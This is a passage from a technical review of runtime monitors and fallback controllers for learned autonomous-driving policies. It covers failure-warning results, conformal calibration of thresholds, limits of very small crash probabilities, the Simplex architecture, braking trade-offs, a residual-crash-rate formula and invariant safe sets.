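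In the results below, "ranking" is how often a random moment before a failure scored higher than a random other moment.

| Policy | Ranking | Failures with a warning, threshold chosen on the test routes | Failures with a warning, threshold fixed beforehand | False-alarm rate, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 83.3% | 49.7% | 43.7% | 5.20% |
| UniAD | 86.8% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 5.65% |
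| VAD | 85.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 5.77% |

For the third column, Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the 44 test routes themselves, so that false alarms covered at most 5% of the frames (simulator steps) that did not precede a failure. With thresholds chosen on the validation routes instead, all three false-alarm rates exceeded 5%. The share of failures with a warning rose for two policies and fell for DriveTransformer, where the simpler monitor, which tracks changes in the plan, caught more failures with fewer false alarms. The test counted only the first failure on each route, so each percentage is based on at most 44 routes.

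Some of the successful warnings are probably coincidences, because a single frame with an alarm in the last two seconds before a failure counted as a warning. One of the other monitors in the comparison ranked DriveTransformer's moments no better than chance, at 49.6%, but with its threshold chosen on the test routes, it gave a warning before 32.0% of the failures.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also higher than it sounds. The simulator runs at 20 frames a second, so an average of one frame every second would trigger a false alarm. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the alarms tend to come in runs. Reducing false alarms to one frame an hour would require a rate of about 0.0014%.

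When SRP gave a warning with the thresholds fixed beforehand, the earliest alarm within the two seconds came 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the failure on average. This lead time alone does not establish whether a fallback policy can prevent a crash.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, even if the monitor is poor. Luo and colleagues use it to limit the share of dangerous situations that a warning system misses. In terms of a risk score, their approach works like this:

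1. Engineers collect recorded situations that turned out to be dangerous, and note the monitor's score shortly before each. Suppose there are nine.
2. They sort the scores: 0.12, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.95.
3. They set the threshold at the second lowest score, so that the monitor raises an alarm at 0.31 or higher.
4. When a new dangerous situation arises, its score is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: below 0.12, between 0.12 and 0.31, and so on up to above 0.95. Two of the ten places are below the threshold, so the chance of a missed failure is 20%.

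Setting the threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores gives a miss rate of k/(n + 1), ignoring ties. A poor monitor gives low scores to some dangerous situations, which lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms, but the limit on missed failures still holds.

A stricter limit on the miss rate requires more dangerous examples. With nine examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 10%, and a limit of 5% takes at least 19. Luo and colleagues proved that a system that uses only the order of the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + n)ε, where n is the number of dangerous examples and ε is the limit on the miss rate. To meet a 5% limit with nine examples, such a system would have to raise a false alarm in at least half of all safe situations. In practice, they found that about 30 dangerous examples were enough for a 5% limit with few false alarms.

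The test used nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, and a network that predicted how other road users would move. A situation counted as dangerous if another road user came within a set distance, even without a crash. The miss rate stayed below the limit, and the false-alarm rate was very low.

#### What the guarantee leaves open

The 20% in the example is an average over all the sets of nine examples that engineers might have collected. The real miss rate with the set they do collect may be higher, and there is about a 7% chance that it is above 40%. Engineers need more data to guarantee a limit on the miss rate of their particular threshold with 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues use a formula that requires about 600 dangerous examples for a 5% limit, although a threshold that caught all of 59 fresh dangerous examples would also meet that standard.

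The guarantee also allows missed warnings to occur together. Luo and colleagues say this matters little to a driver who will probably never be in more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. For example, fog could blind a thousand cars on the same morning. They found that missed warnings were not strongly correlated in two sets of real driving data.

Engineers can also calibrate on uneventful drives instead of dangerous ones, which limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes this approach for robot arms. According to the paper, the limit on false alarms is not strictly guaranteed in use, because data from one run are correlated over time, and wear and sensor drift later change the data.

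Both problems violate the method's main assumption, exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. When this assumption fails, the new score is not equally likely to fall in each of the ten places.

#### Certifying the distance to other vehicles

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, handle part of this problem by treating each drive as one example. They aimed to guarantee a minimum distance between a car's planned path and everyone else over the next four seconds. They used 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with 150 for calibration and 150 for testing.

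For each of the 150 calibration drives, they subtracted the real clearance from the predicted one, so a result of 0.5 means the prediction was half a metre too optimistic. They sorted the results and used the 136th lowest as a correction, which is large enough for a new drive with at least 90% probability. With a simple prediction of where others would go, the correction was 1.43 metres. A path with a predicted clearance of 2 metres therefore has a real clearance of at least 0.57 metres, with the same probability.

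On the test drives, the real clearance was at least as large as the guaranteed clearance 93.3% of the time, but only 68.7% of the paths were certified, meaning that their guaranteed clearance was zero or more. Chang and Ahmed then made the guarantee more useful by replacing the simple prediction with the average of the worst 10% or 30% of sampled futures, though its validity still came from the calibration. The change reduced the correction to 0.03 metres and raised the share of certified paths to 87.3%, with coverage of 96.0% to 96.7%.

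The 10% limit applies to all drives, not just those with certified paths. If a system certified 200 of 1,000 paths, up to 100 of those 200 could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In the actual test, one to three of the 150 drives had a wrongly certified path.

In these recordings, the other road users could not react to the car's new path. Chang and Ahmed also ran their planner in a closed-loop simulation, but they used an uncalibrated rule there and claim no guarantee for it.

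#### Why closed-loop driving strains the assumption

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested conformal margins in closed loop on simulated cars with adaptive cruise control. A simple model predicted the car's state a tenth of a second ahead, assuming the car in front would keep its speed. They used 500 recorded steps to calculate an error bound of 0.092 that should hold for 90% of new steps, and required the car to keep an extra margin of that size.

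The bound held on 97.0% of individual steps when they were taken separately, but it failed at least once in every one of 120 simulated 500-step drives. Even if the errors had been independent, a 3% failure rate at each step would leave almost no chance of 500 successes in a row.

About 97% of the errors occurred while the car in front was changing speed. Braking at 4 metres per second squared changes that car's speed by 0.4 metres per second in one step, more than four times the bound. The calibration steps came from steady cruising, so they were not exchangeable with steps in which the car ahead brakes. Exceeding the bound did not usually lead to danger, and in 79.2% of the drives the car always kept the required distance.

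One remedy is to calibrate on the largest error in each drive, which gave Zhou and colleagues a bound of about 0.40 to 0.41. This bound applies to drives made with the old margin. A car with a wider margin brakes earlier and encounters different situations, so its largest errors may change too. Zhou and colleagues say that engineers must therefore calibrate again after widening the margin, or prove a limit on how much the drives have changed.

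Better coverage does not necessarily make the car safer. In one comparison of 180 drives, keeping the margin from shrinking below its original value raised coverage from 83.6% to 90.4% but did not change the outcome of any drive.

### Very small probabilities

The error rates in these studies are 5% or 10%, while a crash budget may allow each decision less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) investigated whether models learned from human driving can support probabilities nearly that small. They argue that safety-critical driving needs a failure probability δ below 10⁻⁸ for each ten-second plan. The lowest value they found in earlier work was 0.001, which would allow a safety violation every few hours.

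They cut the highD dataset, drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, into ten-second pieces. For each test piece, they looked for training pieces with similar surrounding traffic in which the car's path over the first two seconds was within two feet of the test car's. They fitted a model to these matches and drew the region that should contain the test car with probability 1 − δ. Then they checked whether the test car left this region within a two-second planning horizon. If the model is right, a fraction δ of the test cars should leave it.

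Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the task easier than it would be in a real car:

- They tested the models only in situations with close matches in the training data.
- They assumed that the recorded traffic was representative of the traffic a car would meet.
- They gave the models the lane that each driver was heading for.

#### Gaussian models

Many motion predictors describe uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The Gaussian was roughly accurate at probability levels (δ) of 0.01 or more. Below that, the models often got the probability of rare events wrong by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low δ.

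More training data doesn't help if the model assumes the wrong shape for the distribution. In an artificial test, the researchers fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 points drawn from a bell curve with uneven noise added. At low δ, about ten times as many new points fell outside the region as the model predicted, and adding training data made no difference.

Making the region larger also restricts where the car can drive. In one motorway example, a region of five standard deviations extended into the lanes on either side, because drivers occasionally swerve. A car that had to stay out of such regions could rarely drive alongside another vehicle.

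#### Learning the boundary from data

Quantile regression doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. Cheng and colleagues used it to look for the smallest region that contained a share 1 − δ of the matching paths. This worked much better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly at lower values. For example, 200 matching paths are too few to locate a boundary that only one path in 10,000 would cross.

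They then varied the amount of training data and recorded the smallest δ at which the bounds were still accurate to within a fixed factor. On several sections of motorway, this δ was almost exactly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so a probability ten times smaller required ten times as much driving. Extrapolating to 10⁻⁸ gave trillions of kilometres. All the cars and lorries in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

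That extrapolates across many orders of magnitude, but there are good reasons to expect the trend to continue. The researchers found the same pattern in artificial data, and it agrees with a theoretical lower bound on how many examples a learner needs. Other methods had similar trouble. One that draws a region around all observed paths needed 40,000 matching paths to reach a δ of about 10⁻⁴. A generative model, which produces random possible futures, would need more than a day to generate enough of them for a δ of 10⁻⁸, even if each took only a thousandth of a second.

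The study shows that a probabilistic guarantee based on a predicted region can be wrong by orders of magnitude, even in familiar traffic. It does not estimate how often cars would crash, because a car can leave the predicted region without crashing. Cheng and colleagues suggest relying less on learned probabilities and more on rules that people can be expected to follow, such as that a driver who slows down to let another car merge will not then speed up and hit it. They also note that two independent sensors, each with an error probability of 10⁻⁴, will both be wrong with probability 10⁻⁸, but they doubt that predictors of human behaviour are independent in this way.

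#### Assuming a shape for the tail

The theoretical bound applies to methods that have to work for any distribution. If engineers know how the probabilities of extreme events fall off, they can extrapolate from fewer data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, propose such a shape. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation, and studied how far real accelerations deviated from the prediction. Their formula for a deviation of more than x standard deviations is

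P = (1 + x/a)^(1/k)

where a is positive and k is negative. With a at 5 and k at −0.21, close to the study's average, the probability is 3.7% at five standard deviations and 0.5% at ten. For a bell curve it is about six in ten million at five, and practically zero at ten.

Across datasets from three continents, including highD, deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average 71,000 times as common as the Gaussian model predicted. They were on average 0.88 times as common as the new formula predicted, which is a close match. If the Gaussian model was a standard bell curve, about 4% of deviations were that large. This is the most that any distribution allows when the standard deviation is correct, so part of the gap probably arose because the network predicted too little spread.

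In simulation, the new formula produced much more realistic crash rates than Gaussian deviations did. With Gaussian deviations, human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although the real rate of about two per million miles would give around 70. With the new formula, they had 3.1 per million. Automated vehicles had 1.3 per million, compared with reference figures of 0.6 to 1.0. These comparisons only test the average over all driving, so the formula could match that average and still be wrong about a particular left turn.

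Engineers can also extrapolate using extreme value theory. They record near misses, for instance the shortest time to collision in each hour, fit a curve to these extremes and extend it to the point of contact. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), Åsljung and colleagues needed far less driving than a conventional test would, and their collision estimates were consistent with traffic statistics. The estimates depended heavily on which measure of closeness they used. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes later work that applied the theory to data from automated vehicles' own sensors to estimate short-term crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

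### How calibration is lost in use

#### Distribution shift

A monitor that is well calibrated when it leaves the laboratory may lose its calibration when the traffic changes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes, and explains that engineers then can't simply reuse their old calibration data. Zhou and colleagues proved that, for a single step, coverage can fall by up to ε if the old and new error distributions differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With an ε of 0.05, a 90% bound might hold only 85% of the time. They did not estimate ε for their own system, and estimating it for a real road would require data from that road.

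The correction a car needs can depend heavily on where it drives. In Chang and Ahmed's results, the correction for the simple prediction was 0.15 metres when they calibrated on Pittsburgh drives alone and 2.70 metres when they used only Singapore drives. A car calibrated in Pittsburgh might have used far too small a correction in Singapore, although each figure comes from only 50 drives. The effect of SRP's thresholds also changed with the routes. On two other sets of routes, the false-alarm rates ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%, and the share of UniAD's failures that came with a warning fell to 50.0% on one of them.

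Recalibrating after a shift may take only a few dozen dangerous examples, as Luo and colleagues point out, but someone has to notice the shift and collect the examples. That is hardest for rare situations. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that driving has a "heavy tail", meaning a huge number of situations, each very rare, that are together too common to ignore. Suppose 100,000 such situations each occur once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average, but a million miles of data will include only about 1% of them.

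Many of these situations are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a driver who stops at a stop sign on a fixed pole can then go, but one who stops at a sign held by a construction worker must wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman also warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations missing from their training data. A calibration curve is unlikely to reveal this overconfidence, because held-out data from the same collection usually lack the same situations.

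#### Selection of underestimated risks

Calibration can also fail in unchanged traffic, because a policy does not choose its actions at random. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.001 to a large group of possible lane changes. Nine in ten carry no risk. The rest have a crash probability of 0.01, because the gap is shorter than the sensors indicate. The average is 0.001, so the monitor is calibrated for this group. But moving into a short gap often saves time, and a policy trained to make good progress may favour it. If half of the policy's lane changes are into these short gaps, the average crash probability across all its lane changes is 0.005, five times the score.

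A stricter threshold does not remove this bias, because the safe and dangerous lane changes have the same score.

Chang and Ahmed calibrate after the planner has chosen a path. Their planner considers 15 possible paths, and they measured the error only for the one it selected, so the correction includes any tendency to select paths with overestimated clearance. The correction is reliable only if the whole procedure stays fixed, including how the planner proposes paths, how it ranks them and what it does when none is acceptable. Given the same 15 paths, their selection rule and the original planner's chose different ones in about 90% of the 300 drives. A correction calibrated on one rule's choices may therefore be wrong for the other's.

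## Building the fallback and switching to it in time

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor can only warn of a crash, and the fallback policy has to prevent it. It can do so only if the car is in a state the fallback can still recover from, enough time remains, and the sensors it relies on work. The fallback's commands must also reach the brakes and steering, regardless of what the learned policy outputs.

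### The Simplex architecture

Many systems that pair a learned controller with a simpler one follow a design called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. A high-performance controller normally runs the system but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller does something simple, such as stopping, and a monitor selects which of the two is active. In a monitored car, the learned policy is the high-performance controller and the fallback policy is the safe one.

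Lui Sha, who pioneered Simplex, explained the idea with sorting programs in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). A fast program that is too complex to verify runs alongside a slow one that engineers have proved correct. A small verified component makes sure that the fast program only rearranges the list, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

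In driving, it may be impossible to tell whether an action is correct. A Simplex monitor therefore checks whether the safe controller could still keep the car safe after the action. If it might not, the monitor rejects the action. Otherwise, the monitor allows the action, even though it may be incorrect.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its backup uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle. For a car, these conditions are the states from which the fallback can still avoid a crash, which engineers call the recoverable region.

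The safe controller does not have to match the abilities of the high-performance one. For example, a fallback that only stops the car does not need to be able to merge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, and lists emergency braking and driving at restricted speed among the possible safe controllers.

Sha says that engineers of such a system must verify that faults in the complex part do not corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The system does not meet these requirements if a learned policy can freeze a computer that the fallback also needs, however well the fallback drives.

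### How early the switch must come

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v, and the alarm comes w seconds before the impact. The car is then a distance vw from the obstacle. It travels at full speed for a delay of t seconds while the system switches and the brakes engage, and then slows at a rate b, which takes a further distance of v²/(2b). Dividing by v shows that it can stop in time only if

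w ≥ t + v/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, v/(2b) is 1.25 seconds. The alarms from SRP, the probe of three driving policies, came 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before a failure on average, which would leave 0.15 to 0.45 seconds for the delay. At 30 metres per second, v/(2b) is about 1.9 seconds, so such an alarm would come too late even with no delay. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would come too late even at 20 metres per second.

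Designers can also limit the car's speed so that the fallback always has enough room. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and a simple geometric algorithm. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + c, where k and c depend on the sensor and the settings. Because the required height increases with distance, the shortest obstacle that matters determines how far away detection is guaranteed, and that distance determines the highest safe speed.

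Suppose k is 0.02 and c is 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers a one-metre-tall obstacle up to 40 metres away and a half-metre-tall obstacle up to 15 metres away. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car could drive at up to about 21.6 metres per second if it only had to stop for the taller obstacle, but at no more than 12 if it had to stop for either.

The fallback can also take over late. In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues (2023) built one that intervenes only in a critical state, where only a restricted set of actions still guarantees that the car can avoid a collision later. This keeps needless takeovers rare. But a later switch relies more on accurate estimates of how the car and everything around it will move, so the controller allows for uncertainty in both. They tested it in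 simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle, and it significantly reduced the number of collisions in demanding simulated scenarios.

### Four kinds of fallback

**Hard braking** requires the least, only working brakes and a system that can detect that something is in the way. It is also the quickest fallback, but it cannot prevent a collision if the car no longer has room to stop, and it may leave the car stopped in a bad place.

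**A rule-based planner** can also steer, hold the car's speed or keep its distance, so it may avoid a crash when braking is not enough. But it needs an accurate picture of the road and good predictions of what other road users will do. Simulations can make this look easier than it is. The fallback in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), for example, is a rule-based planner that reads the true positions of other road users directly from the simulator, which no real car can do.

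**A minimal-risk stop** brings the car to rest gently, preferably out of the way of traffic. Stopping from 20 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 100 metres, and reaching the hard shoulder also requires steering and a clear path. A stop like this is suitable when a sensor starts to fail or the system can't make sense of a road layout, but not when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead.

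**Human takeover** gives control to a driver, who may understand a situation that no program was designed for. But the driver first has to notice the alarm, look at the road and work out what is wrong. If that takes three seconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in that time, and by the formula above the alarm would have to come 4.9 seconds before the impact. Sha also counts human operators among the complex components that nobody can verify, so a system that hands over to a driver has no verified safe controller in the Simplex sense.

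### When braking causes the crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. A false alarm makes the front car brake at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. About 2.4 seconds after the front car starts braking, the rear car hits it at a relative speed of 8 metres per second (29 kilometres per hour).

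If the front car had braked at 4 metres per second squared instead, the same driver could have avoided the collision with a gap of at least 11 metres throughout. But the front car would have needed 50 metres to stop instead of 25. The right braking force therefore depends on what is in front of the car and behind it. A fallback that always brakes as hard as possible is sure to be the better choice only when the alarm is correct and nobody is following closely.

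A car can also be a hazard once it has stopped. A car that stops halfway through a left turn may be in the path of oncoming traffic, and one that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the vehicles behind it.

### The residual crash rate

One formula can combine the benefit of preventing crashes with the harm from needless takeovers. Let r be the learned policy's crash rate without a monitor, and d the share of those crashes for which the alarm comes in time. Let f be the probability that the fallback still crashes after such an alarm.

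Without the monitor there are r crashes. A share 1 − d of them goes ahead because the alarm is missing or late. In the remaining share d, the fallback takes over and fails with probability f. Needless takeovers, in which the learned policy would have driven safely, occur at a rate a, and each causes a crash with probability g. The residual crash rate is therefore

r[(1 − d) + d f] + a g

Take r = 10 and a = 100 per million miles, with d = 0.7, f = 0.1 and g = 0.005. These figures are only an illustration:

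| Source of crashes | Calculation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late alarm | 10 × 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Timely alarm, but the fallback fails | 10 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Needless takeover | 100 × 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4.2 |

The monitor and fallback prevent more than half of the crashes. Even a perfect fallback, with f and g at zero, would leave 3.0 crashes per million miles, so better alarms would help more here than better braking.

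Lowering the threshold would raise both d and a. If d rose to 0.9 and a to 1,000, the residual rate would be 1.9 + 5.0 = 6.9, which is higher than before. With these values of r, f and g, each percentage point added to d prevents 0.09 crashes per million miles, so it lowers the residual rate only if it adds fewer than 18 needless takeovers over the same distance.

Keeping needless takeovers to 100 per million miles is demanding, because at an average of 30 miles per hour it allows only one every 333 hours. One every hour would be about 33,000 per million miles. With g at 0.005, these would cause 167 crashes, nearly 17 times as many as the learned policy would have without a monitor. A system with frequent false alarms is acceptable only if its takeovers are gentle enough that they very rarely cause crashes.

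The formula counts all crashes equally, although hitting a pedestrian is much worse than a low-speed bump from behind. Its terms also affect one another. If an engineer counts later alarms as timely, d rises, but f rises too because the fallback starts from worse positions.

### Fewer collisions, more waiting

SafetyNet, the 2021 system that checks a learned planner's paths against hand-written rules, cut simulated collisions by 95%. In the formula, this means d(1 − f) was at least 0.95, so the checks must have caught at least 95% of the planner's collisions in time. They probably did so partly because many of the planner's mistakes were simple to detect. Vitelli and colleagues found that the planner often cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as if they were ordinary-sized. A program can catch both errors by comparing outlines, without understanding traffic.

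The fallback also reduced uncomfortable braking by 92%, so takeovers were not usually emergency stops. But the car drove more slowly, and cases in which it fell well behind the human driver's recorded progress rose from 213.9 to 277.0 per 1,000 miles.

The simulation may have understated the harm from needless takeovers, because other road users kept to their recorded paths but could adjust their speed to avoid collisions. Real drivers who are following too closely don't always adjust in time. The San Francisco drives couldn't settle the question, because they covered only 150 miles and had safety drivers on board. Even at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, only about 0.7 collisions would be expected over that distance.

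*AutoAgent0* (2026), by researchers at UCLA and three other American universities, allows a direct comparison between braking and a more ambitious fallback. The system adds checks and a fallback to an existing driving policy without retraining it. A rule-based verifier scores each proposed path for predicted collisions, position on the road and progress. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing, or passing an obstacle in the next lane. The software turns the chosen manoeuvre into candidate paths and checks these too. If none passes, the car brakes.

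The researchers added the parts one at a time to a policy called SparseDriveV2. They tested each version on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 simulated routes, half of which contain hazards or layouts designed to be unfamiliar:

| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the verifier, and braking as the fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With corrections to what the verifier is told about the scene | 0.050 | 74.0% |
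| With recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Giving the fallback more manoeuvres nearly tripled collisions compared with braking alone, but it also got the car past obstacles that would otherwise have stopped it for good. A car that stops and never restarts counts as a failure in the success rate, just as a crash does. Judged only on collisions, braking alone was better, at least in a simulator where a stationary car is fairly safe.

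Changing the verifier's threshold produced a similar trade-off. On 34 of the routes, the car had two collisions and ran out of time on two routes at the chosen threshold of 0.43. At 0.84, it had no collisions but ran out of time on 12 routes. The best threshold is uncertain with so few routes. At 0.45, almost the same as the chosen threshold, the car had five collisions.

### Failures after the alarm

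*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* provides the clearest example, in simulation, of alarms that did not prevent failure. The researchers deliberately gave a car faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or take a route too long for its remaining fuel. Their monitor predicted where each command would lead and triggered a fallback that kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. Across 108 runs, the success rate was 73% with this monitor, up from 44%. A Simplex monitor that checked only for immediate driving danger left the rate at 44%.

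The fallback had already activated in all 30 of the remaining failures that the paper analysed. In 24 of them the car breached the driving-safety limits, which cover closeness to a collision and to the edge of the road, and 21 happened in dense traffic. The paper concludes that the main weakness was the fallback's limited ability to recover. This is plausible, because a car that only slows down can't escape every difficulty caused by a bad command. But nine of the 30 failures also involved a late or missing detection, and a better fallback might not have prevented those.

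Extending the monitor's predictions from one step ahead to four raised the share of successful runs from 52% to 72% and cut fallback activations from about 17 per run to about five. Earlier warnings led to fewer activations, probably because the car got into fewer dangerous situations.

A SafetyNet failure shows how a car can leave the recoverable region even though every path passes the checks. The learned planner had brought the car close to the center line, as the rules allowed. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path could not keep a comfortable distance from it.

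#### A braking request that lost

*AutoAgent0* also describes several rival systems built around the same driving policy. One used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. When animals crossed the road, the RSS system requested braking, but the car followed the learned policy's original plan because that plan had a higher score. The car then braked too late to prevent collisions.

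This failure came from the rule for replacing a plan, not from detection. In the comparison, a rival system's proposal could replace the original plan only if it passed the verifier and scored higher. The score gives progress and time to collision a weight of 5/12 each, and lane keeping 2/12. If the software predicts no collision within the next few seconds, a plan that drives on can score 1, while a plan that brakes and makes 40% of the expected progress scores 0.75. RSS itself does not require its braking response to outscore another plan, so the result should not count against its safety rules.

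Another rival system measured the driving policy's uncertainty from the policy's scores for its 32 best candidate paths. It intervened only after three high readings in a row. In one run with a pedestrian in the lane, uncertainty did not stay high for three readings, so the system did not intervene and the car hit the pedestrian.

#### Time that the simulator gave away

In *AutoAgent0*'s simulated drives, the vision-language model typically took about 4.2 seconds to return a recovery manoeuvre, and the simulator paused until it did. A real car at 15 metres per second would have travelled 63 metres in that time. The learned policy's ordinary planning also took about 0.4 seconds per call on the test computers, while the simulation treated it as happening 20 times a second. The paper acknowledges that its safety gains do not demonstrate protection during such a delay in the real world, and says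 that a deployed system would need a separate low-level safety controller that keeps running in the meantime.

A system also has to decide when to return control to the learned policy. If it switches back too early, the policy may drive straight into the same danger again. *AutoAgent0* counted a recovery as successful only if the car then drove normally for five seconds with the verifier's approval, and 67.4% of recoveries met that standard. Some routes still failed later because the car met another hazard.

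### Shared causes of failure

Cheng and colleagues doubted that predictors of human behaviour fail independently, and the same doubt applies to a learned policy and its safety system. If each fails in one of every 10,000 situations, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million only if the failures are independent. In general, it is

P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(safety system fails, given that the policy has failed)

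Suppose low sun or heavy rain often makes both the driving policy and the safety system fail, so that the safety system fails in one in ten of the situations where the policy fails. Both then fail in one of every 100,000 situations, a thousand times as often as if the failures were independent. Testing each system separately would not reveal this, since each would still fail in one of every 10,000 situations.

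Some monitors take their input from the policy itself. SafeDAgger's monitor, SRP and CATPlan read the policy's internal features, and the uncertainty monitor in the *AutoAgent0* comparison read the policy's scores. This takes little compute and can reveal when the policy is performing poorly. But if the policy's image processing has discarded all information about a cyclist, these monitors can't detect the cyclist either.

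SafetyNet's planner and its hand-written checks also relied on the same perception system to locate other road users. The simulation used recordings of that system's output, so it could not count crashes into things the system had failed to detect.

Bansal and colleagues worked out when a safety layer may use information from the learned part of a car's software. They drew the software as a diagram in which arrows show how faults can spread. In the diagram, the safety layer's own detector, which uses laser scans, backs up the learned obstacle detector. If the safety layer takes no learned input, a fault in an earlier processing step can cause errors in the learned detector but not in the backup.

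Suppose the safety layer also uses the output of that earlier step. When both the step and the learned detector are faulty, the probability that the fault reaches the car's planning rises from zero to f₁f₃. The factor f₃ is the probability that the faulty step also misleads the safety layer, and f₁ is the probability that a detection fault then affects the plan. If f₃ is 0.2 and f₁ is 0.5, the fault reaches planning 10% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit the safety layer from using anything that feeds into the detector it checks.

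The safety layer can still use the learned lane markings, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other in the paper's diagram. Lane information made the safety layer much less disruptive. In simulations with an undetected obstacle in a neighbouring lane, a safety layer without lane information braked to a full stop so often that the car finished only one run in ten. With lane information, the car finished seven in ten, because the safety layer could respond to most of these obstacles by easing off the accelerator. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned policy alone crashed in all ten runs, while both safety layers prevented every collision.

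The permission depends on a narrow meaning of independence, because lane markings and obstacles both came from a single learned model, TransFuser++, and from the same cameras and laser scanner. A fault in that shared input could corrupt both at once, and the car might then ignore an obstacle wrongly placed in another lane. Bansal and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover simultaneous faults in lane and obstacle detection. It also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

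### Learned and classical stacks in one car

NVIDIA, which supplies driving software and computers to carmakers, runs a classical safety stack in parallel with a learned one. Ksenia Se described the design in Turing Post in 2026 after a test drive and an interview with Ali Kani of NVIDIA's automotive business. The learned stack turns sensor data into a planned path, while the classical stack detects signs, predicts collision risk and enforces explicit rules. For example, if the learned stack found a gap for a right turn at a red light but a sign prohibited the turn, the classical stack would block it.

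The learned side draws on the Alpamayo family of models. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 1 as an open model with 10 billion parameters that takes video from several cameras and produces a path and a written account of its reasoning. One intended use is as an offline teacher for smaller models that can run in a car, so testing Alpamayo 1 would not test the software that drives the car.

The Mercedes that Se rode in was a Level 2 system, in which the human driver supervises at all times and is the final fallback. Se noticed some hesitation and "ghost" braking (braking for no apparent reason). If the classical stack causes such braking, it is a needless takeover. At Level 4, the system itself must perform the fallback within the conditions it is designed for. NVIDIA's planned hardware for that level has two main computers, 14 cameras, nine radars and a laser scanner, so that the car can keep operating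 if one part fails. The second computer protects against a hardware fault in the first, but not against a misread scene if both run the same detection software on the same images.

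## Guarantees that hold in the worst case, and what they assume

The residual crash rate depends on quantities that engineers can only estimate, such as the share of alarms that come in time. Engineers can avoid these estimates with a worst-case guarantee, which needs only limits on what the car and other road users might do.

### Safe sets and classical shields

The usual tool is an invariant safe set, a collection of crash-free states that the car can always stay inside. For every state s in the set S, there must be an action a such that

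f(s, a, w) ∈ S for every permitted disturbance w

Here f gives the next state, and w stands for everything the car does not control, such as how hard the car in front brakes. The car has to act before it knows w, so it needs a single action that works for every permitted value of w.

Suppose the only danger is a stationary obstacle at distance d, and the car can brake at 6 to 8 metres per second squared, depending on the road surface. The states in which d is more than v²/12 form an invariant safe set, because under full braking the distance needed to stop shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the obstacle. At 30 metres per second, the boundary is 75 metres. Assuming braking of 8 metres per second squared would put the boundary at 56 metres, but that set would not be invariant, because a car 60 metres away could not stop in time on a poor surface.

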